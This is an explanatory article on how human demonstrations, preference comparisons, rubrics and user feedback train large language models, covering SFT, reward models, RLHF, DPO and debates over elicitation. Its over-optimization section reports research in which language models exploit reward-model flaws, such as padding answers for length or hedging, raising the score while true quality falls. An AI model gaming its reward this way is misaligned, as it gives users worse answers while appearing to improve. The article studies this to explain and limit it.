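# Human labelling and preference data in the training of frontier AI models

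## What people contribute to a language model, and when

Human labelling is the work of writing, comparing, grading and correcting the material from which an AI model learns. In much of this work for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a person reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. These records are called preference data. Developers also pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write answers, set tasks and draw up marking schemes, and they collect ratings and conversations from their users.

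There is still dispute about how much human input adds to what a model can do, given that the model has already been trained on a large part of the written internet. There is also dispute about whether all of this input belongs to training, or whether some of it is better described as people continuing to interact with a system already in use. Both questions are unclear until one knows what a person provides, when they provide it, and what the model gets from it.

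### The stages of training

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to an input. Training software sets the weights, rather than people writing them by hand. It feeds the model an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

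Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The software compares the prediction with the actual token, adjusts the weights, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text. If someone pastes in a contract, it may well produce more clauses instead of a review.

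Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering). It uses far more labour relative to its computation than pre-training does. According to Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that learned from human feedback, training on example answers took 4.9 and training on human preferences took 60. The annotators' wages are a separate cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It still describes post-training as "highly labour-intensive", although synthetic data (training examples that a model generates) is reducing the labour.

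In deployment, developers put the model into a product with a chat window, filters, web search and other tools. They then gather feedback and often train the model further, so the stages overlap, and the use of one version can help shape the next.

### The kinds of human input

Developers mostly keep secret how much of each kind of input goes into a current model. Some of the public information comes from summaries that follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family. These summaries establish little more than that certain kinds of data exist, and none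 of the three companies states how much of its data people made specifically for training. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's summary, finds that it describes the data only at a high level, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no credit for disclosing how it acquires data.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the kinds of contribution. A developer hires a commercial lawyer to help its model review contracts better. She is reviewing a software supply agreement. Clause 14 caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, which is ordinary. But clause 1 excludes the cost of a data breach from the definition of "Losses", so the customer could recover nothing for the event it fears most. The current model explains clause 14 correctly but misses the exclusion in clause 1.

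| Input | Who supplies it | Stage | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written for other purposes | Authors of web pages, books, code, papers | Pre-training | Text to predict |
| Demonstration | Annotators and experts | Post-training | An answer or series of actions to imitate |
| Preference comparison | Annotators, experts, sometimes users | Post-training | Usually a score from a second model that has learned from the choices |
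| Correction of a reasoning step | Mostly experts | Post-training | A score for one step, or a better step to imitate |
| Rubric | Experts | Post-training, and testing | A score for the criteria that the answer meets |
| Task or environment | Experts and engineers | Post-training, and testing | A situation to act in, and a score for the result |
| User signal | People using a released product | After deployment, for a later round of training | A score, or a conversation to learn from |

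The lawyer may already have contributed without knowing it, if she once published an article on liability clauses and a crawler copied it. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources of pre-training text as archived web pages, code repositories, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Web pages from the archive Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. The people who wrote these texts were writing for other readers. Her article would give the model perhaps a few thousand tokens to predict, with no sign that she knows more about contracts than the author of the next page.

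In post-training she writes for the model on purpose. She first writes a demonstration, a review memo that starts with the definition in clause 1, explains how it affects clause 14 and offers replacement wording. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's weights so that it reproduces her memo token by token. The model also picks up habits of hers that have nothing to do with law, such as a fondness for numbered headings. InstructGPT's training began with answers that annotators had written. OpenAI used about 40 annotators, mostly English speakers, and acknowledged that they did not represent everyone who would use the model.

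Writing a good memo might take the lawyer an afternoon, but choosing between two takes much less time. The model produces two reviews of the agreement, and she picks review B, which is blunt but catches the definition, over review A, which is long and well laid out but misses it. A single preference comparison like this carries very little information, because it records which answer she preferred but not why. Her choice usually reaches the language model indirectly. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on many such choices until it can score new answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Anthropic says in a legal notice that reviewers evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. If most reviewers in the lawyer's place had preferred A for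 its layout, the reward model would have learned to give higher scores to well-laid-out answers.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an expert can correct those too. The lawyer finds the model's reasoning sound until it gives "Losses" the everyday meaning. She marks that step as wrong or rewrites it. Her correction shows where the mistake is, which a comparison of finished reviews cannot do. Researchers call a score for individual steps a process reward. Little public evidence shows how much of this work frontier developers buy from people. *LexReward* (2026), a paper on training legal models, cites earlier work on process rewards in criminal law, but that work covered a single task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention step-by-step corrections in their summaries.

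With a rubric, the lawyer spells out her reasons in advance, as a list of weighted criteria. Hers might give 10 points for noticing that the definition excludes data breaches, 5 for workable replacement wording, 3 for putting the most serious problem first, and minus 8 for citing a statute that does not exist. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal test tasks, expresses the scoring rule as a sum, which for a single task comes to

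$$S(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \models c_j\}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the answer, $m$ the number of criteria, $c_j$ a criterion and $p_j$ its points. The last factor is 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 otherwise. A review scores 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 if it catches the definition and puts it first, but offers no new wording and invents a statute.

One rubric in *PRBench* (2025), for a question about an indictment for wiretapping, gives 10 points for citing a particular precedent and 3 for suggesting a talk with the prosecutor before any motion to dismiss. Rubrics are expensive. In *LexRubric*, three legal experts work on each item in turn, and each expert earns between $44.10 and $73.50 per item.

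Those two collections exist to test models, but the same kind of list can also train them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses expert rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning, and argues that the score shows which parts of a job went wrong. The dataset comes from Surge AI, which sells such data and so has a commercial interest in showing that it works. *LexReward* instead uses rubrics to produce preference data, then uses that data to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

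The lawyer can also build a task instead of working on answers. She puts together a folder with the draft agreement, the client's insurance policy and an email from its finance director, asks for a marked-up draft, and specifies what acceptable work must contain. Engineers place the folder in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader, where the model attempts the job many times. Training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The grader may apply her rubric, or it may run an automatic check, for instance whether the new definition mentions data breaches at all. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Either way, the model receives no example of how she would do the review, so it has to find a good method by trial and error. How good that method is depends heavily on how well she specified success.

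OpenAI comes close to describing this kind of work. It states that it and its vendors create data to improve the model, and that experienced professionals helped to represent "real-world knowledge work". This wording could refer to demonstrations or tasks, so it is unclear which the professionals made.

Some months later the lawyer uses the finished product at her own firm. She accepts one suggested edit, rejects another and clicks thumbs-down on a review that overlooked a renewal date. These actions are user signals. Anthropic lists feedback buttons, chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use, and data from its own employees' work with internal versions. Google names chats with Gemini Apps, and OpenAI names ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with its other products but not on interactions with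 GPT-6 Astra itself. On that pattern, the lawyer's thumbs-down would go toward training a later model, not the one she used. Anthropic says it used both kinds of interaction to train Claude Opus 5.

### Weights and context

The contract the lawyer pasted in, her instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation all went into the context, the text that the model processes to produce its next answer. Context can change an answer a great deal, but none of this text changed the weights while she was using the model. If she adds her firm's checklist of dangerous definitions, the reviews in that conversation may improve at once, but a lawyer at another firm gets no benefit. If the developer trains the model on the same checklist, the weights change, and the answers may change for everyone who uses the new version.

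Türkoğlu recounts two older experiments that isolate the effect of context. In the first, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without examples and 71.2% with worked examples in the prompt, using the same weights. In the second, a system that looked up documents in a 2016 copy of Wikipedia gave the right answer for 70% of the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Replacing the copy changed the system's answers without any retraining of the part that wrote them.

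The effect also appears in current products. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on paired political requests, once with no added instructions and once with the system prompt, the standing instructions the company supplies on its website. The model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of answers without the system prompt and 60.2% with it.

That system prompt, which people wrote, affects every conversation on the site and can stay in place for months, so it is too simple to call weights permanent and context temporary. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) therefore treats what changes and how long the change lasts as separate matters. The lawyer's firm could insert her checklist into every request for years, which would change the product's behaviour for that whole time without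 anyone at the firm changing the model's weights.

### Ability, reliability and style

Human input can change at least three properties of a model, and people who argue about the value of that input often have different properties in mind. Ability is whether the model can do a task at all under suitable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does the task when asked in the ordinary way. Style is the length, tone, order and layout of the answer.

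Suppose the model catches the hidden definition in the lawyer's agreement once in twenty runs before training and nineteen times in twenty afterwards. Her client would say that the model has learned to review contracts. A researcher might instead call this elicitation, which means making a model reliably show an ability it already has. If the count had risen from zero to nineteen, it would be harder to tell whether the ability was new, because the model might have caught the definition before training if the request had been worded differently. If training moves the warning from page four to page one but doesn't change how often the model finds the problem, it has changed the model's style, though the client may value that just as much.

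The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably can be wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites measurements from 2025 in which the best systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but the example shows how much an estimate of a model's ability depends on the success rate required.

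The properties changed separately in the InstructGPT project. In Türkoğlu's summary of the results, annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more reliable on tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, adding unsupported information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But preference training lowered scores on some public language tests, including translation, and mixing in more pre-training recovered only part of the loss. In another experiment, training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation scores, as judged by GPT-4, but hardly changed its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A preference for one model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model knows more.

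A more recent comparison separates ability from reliability differently. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects. The models had no web access and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones.

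## How demonstrations and comparisons change a model's weights

Demonstrations and preference comparisons both change a model's weights through a loss, a number that gets lower as the model fits the human data better. Training lowers the loss through small adjustments to the weights, called gradient steps. Most of the practical differences between the two kinds of data come from their different losses.

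### Demonstrations

Suppose the developer trains its model on the lawyer's memo about the supply agreement. Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of her memo. A model with weights $\theta$ gives every possible next token a probability, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the token she actually wrote, after the request and the earlier part of the memo. The SFT loss is

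$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training on demonstrations uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, applied to text that somebody wrote for the purpose. The loss usually excludes the tokens in the request. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, describes setting the loss to zero on the user's tokens so that the model learned to write answers rather than requests.

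Suppose the next token in the memo is "Losses", and the model gives it a probability of 2%. That token adds −ln 0.02, or 3.9, to the loss. A gradient step raises the model's internal score for "Losses" in proportion to 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the model had given "Losses" a probability of 90%, the increase would have been proportional to only 0.10. Training on the memo therefore changes the model mainly where the lawyer wrote something the model didn't predict.

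The probability of the whole memo is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes compound. If the memo has 600 tokens and their typical probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the whole memo becomes about 144,000 times as likely. The model will still almost certainly never write that exact memo, but the developer is paying for the effect on its other answers. The same weights produce all of them, so similar text becomes more likely in response to similar requests.

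Training gives a token in a heading as much weight as a token in the sentence about data breaches, so the model learns the lawyer's habits along with her judgment. A lower loss also doesn't always mean a better model. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the loss on demonstrations kept out of training got worse after one pass through the data. Annotators still preferred models trained for more passes, and OpenAI settled on 16.

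### From comparisons to a reward model

The main argument for collecting comparisons is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, argues that people can pick the better of two answers well before they could write it. But a choice doesn't give the model any text to imitate, so developers first have to turn choices into scores, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

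The formula starts from the assumption that every answer has a strength, and that two answers win against each other in proportion to their strengths. If one is three times as strong as the other, it wins three times in four. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative. For the lawyer's two reviews, the probability that an annotator prefers B to A is then

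$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,B)} + e^{r(x,A)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big)$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,B)}$ gives the second form, and $\sigma$ is the usual name for that S-shaped function of the difference. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, has to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a loss for each comparison, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected:

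$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives review B a score of 1.2 and review A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks B is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The lawyer picks B, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. A gradient step raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to the 27% chance predicted for A. If she had picked A, the loss would have been 1.31, and the push would have been nearly three times as strong in the other direction.

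Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the annotators' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The lawyer's reasons also don't enter the loss, so the reward model can fit her choices using any feature that tends to go with being chosen.

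In practice the reward model is a language model with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Meta started its reward models from its chat models so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might assign high scores to invented facts.

Lambert objects to reducing people's choices to a single score. Preferences change over time and with the framing of the question, and they can be circular. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three scores can fit all their choices. The measured accuracy of reward models suggests that the method works, but only roughly. In the InstructGPT project, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the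 time, so much higher accuracy was hardly possible.

To get more information from each comparison, Meta asked annotators to rate how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale. When the chosen answer was clearly better, the reward model had to score it higher by a larger margin before the loss became small. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked as significantly different, but in only 54.7% of those they had marked as nearly equal or unsure, close to the 50% expected by chance.

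### Training against the score

RLHF then uses the reward model to train the language model. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

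The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. The other term penalises the model for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer to a request, and the reward model scores it. PPO compares this score with an estimate of what the model would normally get for that request. A gradient step then makes the answer's tokens more likely if it scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below. Annotators don't look at these answers, because the reward model has already been trained on their comparisons. An automatic check or a rubric grade can replace the reward model's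 score in the same formula.

Suppose training has made the model $e^{20}$ times as likely to write review B as the starting model was. Over 600 tokens, that is an average increase of only about 3% per token. With $\beta$ = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which lowers B's score from 1.2 to 0.8.

For the first versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta used a simpler method called rejection sampling. The model wrote many answers to each request, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best one. Meta then fine-tuned the model on that answer as if a person had written it. From the fifth version on, Meta followed this with PPO.

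### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a second model and a great deal of sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. It relies on a mathematical fact that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use. The RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

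The ideal model keeps the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

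The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same request, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and no reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

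The change in the model's own probabilities serves as the reward. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ = 0.1 and training makes review B $e^{5}$ (about 148) times as likely as before and review A 148 times less likely, the difference in the brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. This gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31, as in the earlier example.

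Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. The basic method also learns from a fixed set of answers and does not test new ones during training. DPO doesn't require a reward model, but some developers have trained one anyway. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO on the latest batches of comparisons and also trained a reward model on all of them.

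### InstructGPT as the template

InstructGPT combined SFT, then a reward model, then PPO to train models for general requests, and much later work has followed the same order. Its human datasets were small.

| Stage | Requests for training | Written by annotators | Sent by customers | What annotators supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
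| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from roughly ten times as many pairs as requests. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for requests annotators wrote and 88 for customers' requests.

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of ranking answers, spotting sensitive content and responding to it. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. For most comparisons, only one annotator gave a label. OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

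In the best-known InstructGPT result, annotators preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The gap was larger between models of equal size, where they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. Prompting could therefore provide a good part of the advantage without changing any weights, which is a reason to be careful about calling it new ability. SFT did better than the prompt, and PPO did better than SFT. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the 40 people who had.

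The choice of data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, and both models did slightly worse than the one trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the public collections consisted largely of tasks that software can grade, such as classification. More than half of customers' requests, however, were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

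Preference training lowered scores on four tests: French-to-English translation, the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, and HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion. Mixing in pre-training text raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. A stronger drift penalty worked less well because it greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

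OpenAI told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, which probably had the side effect of making InstructGPT hedge its answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores, and that PPO then amplified the effect.

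### Why the comparisons come in batches

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, but the language model's answers change as training improves it. The lawyer's comparisons trained the reward model to distinguish a review that catches the definition from one that misses it. If every new review catches it, those comparisons are little help in judging which of two good reviews is better. Developers therefore ask the annotators to compare answers from the latest model. Researchers call such data on-policy because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

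Llama 2 is the best-documented case from the period. Meta first set aside millions of demonstrations from outside collections because a much smaller set written by its own vendors gave better results. It stopped collecting demonstrations once it had 27,540. By then, staff who compared 180 human-written answers with the model's found that the model's were often as good, so Meta moved its annotation budget to comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 of them in weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a request and chose between answers from two versions of the model. After each round, Meta trained better reward models and then a better chat model, whose answers annotators compared in the next round.

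In these repeated rounds, the third version learned only from the second version's best answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by also training on top-scoring answers from earlier versions. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds. Annotators sometimes edited the answer they had chosen, which gave a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third.

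Much less has been published about current models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, counts about 160,000 comparisons in the collections that Anthropic released in 2022, but finds no information on the size of its later ones. The fullest recent account of this work is *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF. Lambert commissioned such data at the AI company Hugging Face.

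Lambert's example is a six-week contract of about $500,000, and larger contracts can look very different. Buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The buyer often has to throw out much of the early deliveries while both sides work out what they want. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the vendor keeps delivering, and the buyer pays for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Vendors book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, so a developer can't just wait until its model is ready. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

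He adds that there is little public evidence that on-policy data is needed, even though many developers work as if this were settled. Outsiders can't easily check, because as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series comes closest. Contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, and companies rarely release their labelling instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. How developers divide the work between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown.

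### Over-optimization

Training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and the language model will keep making its answers longer after this stops helping. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

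Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large "gold" model to check the true quality. They did this with PPO and with best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and declined. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the curves were close to

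$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly further drift reduces it. Their values differ between methods. If $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d$ = 2 with a gain of 1. At $d$ = 4 the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than those of the untrained starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per request, and its predictions still fitted when they went to 60,000.

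Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not, so the gain came from new labels rather than extra training. The drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

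Their formula also suggests why repeated batches help. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Each extra round adds something, but less than the one before. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round. The experiments also leave out the errors human annotators make, because they treat the gold model as correct by definition.

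Meta watched for the same problem in Llama 2 by checking its scores against a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence. Still, Llama 2's measured lead over ChatGPT depended partly on the judge. The latest version won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, and more often with Meta's own reward models. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT, it won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The human comparisons used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

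DPO can be overoptimized even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues asked how much quality a given number of comparisons can buy. In their simplified model the gain can be no larger than

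$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted drift ($D_{\text{KL}}$), $s$ the spread in quality among possible answers and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is the smaller, the model hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons contain. If it is the larger, further drift gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

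Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a reward model of 70 billion weights as the judge. The best achievable quality followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, which rose only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data grew 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it flattens. The pattern held when a third of the labels had random errors. The researchers have not yet tested it with human annotators or by training the language model. They only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

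These returns apply when developers add comparisons of the same kind, on answers from the same starting model. They are compatible with Meta's finding that its reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons, because a logarithm never stops rising. They would also give developers a rule for how far to train. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising $K$ by the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3.

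## Three views of how much human input adds to ability

The flattening returns that Aouad and colleagues measured apply only to preference comparisons. Developers also buy demonstrations, rubrics and tasks, and researchers disagree about how much these add to a model's ability. Some think that pre-training supplies nearly all of that ability and that human feedback brings it out. Others credit paid experts with much of the recent progress. A third group sees human labels as an early aid that models need less and less.

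### Pre-training supplies the ability

Lambert holds a moderate form of the first view, which he calls the elicitation theory of post-training. Manning, the publisher of his book on RLHF, summarises the theory as saying that base models already contain a lot of knowledge and capability, which post-training extracts and shapes into useful behaviour.

The small size of the early datasets makes this view plausible. InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations came to about 555,000 tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels, while GPT-3 had already trained on about 300 billion. Half a million tokens could not have taught a model French, contract law and programming, but they could teach it to respond to a request for a contract review by writing the review.

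*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives a more detailed account of how so little data could change a model so much. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's plain-language version, *Persona selection model*, adds that a base model can already simulate the Assistant in a rudimentary way. Post-training then promotes responses in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones.

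If the base model has seen both memos by careful commercial lawyers and forum posts by people who have never read a contract, it could respond to the supply agreement in either manner. The lawyer's demonstration makes the careful manner more likely, perhaps for leases and loans as well as supply agreements. On this account, she has made the model more likely to write like people who check definitions, rather than taught it to check them. But the account is mainly about character, and "refines" leaves room for training that also adds skills.

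A stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that post-training teaches little more than format. It is associated with LIMA, a 2023 experiment that used only 1,000 demonstrations. Lambert rejects it in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, pointing to gains on a range of reasoning tests, including the mathematics competition AIME. He thinks people who still believe that post-training only affects a model's "vibes" are repeating a mistake the field had to overcome in 2023. Writing out a long chain of reasoning can determine whether the answer is right, even though it may look like a matter of style.

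*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is correct, all the gains over 18 months came from post-training and from more computation for reinforcement learning. Lambert could say that GPT-4o contained far more than its first release showed, but someone else could say that post-training taught the later models new skills. Lambert calls this second view the prevailing counterargument to his theory, and notes that early open models had very large fine-tuning datasets, which would be odd if there were nothing to teach.

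### Millidge's argument about data

Much of the case for the second view comes from a dispute about how much each cause contributes to AI progress. Forecasters usually start with compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Newer models also need less compute to reach a given score, and forecasters have called this reduction "algorithmic progress". If a 2025 method needs a tenth of the compute that a 2020 method needed for the same score, its compute efficiency is ten times higher.

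The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (August 2025) that the name "algorithmic progress" is misleading because a large part of the saving comes from better data. By better he means closer to the tasks developers want their models to do or, as he puts it more cynically, closer to the tests.

His main example compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages that happened to contain some mathematics and code, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to the difference between a child from the jungle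 and one whose parents have drilled it for the exam since birth. Llama 2 probably still knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

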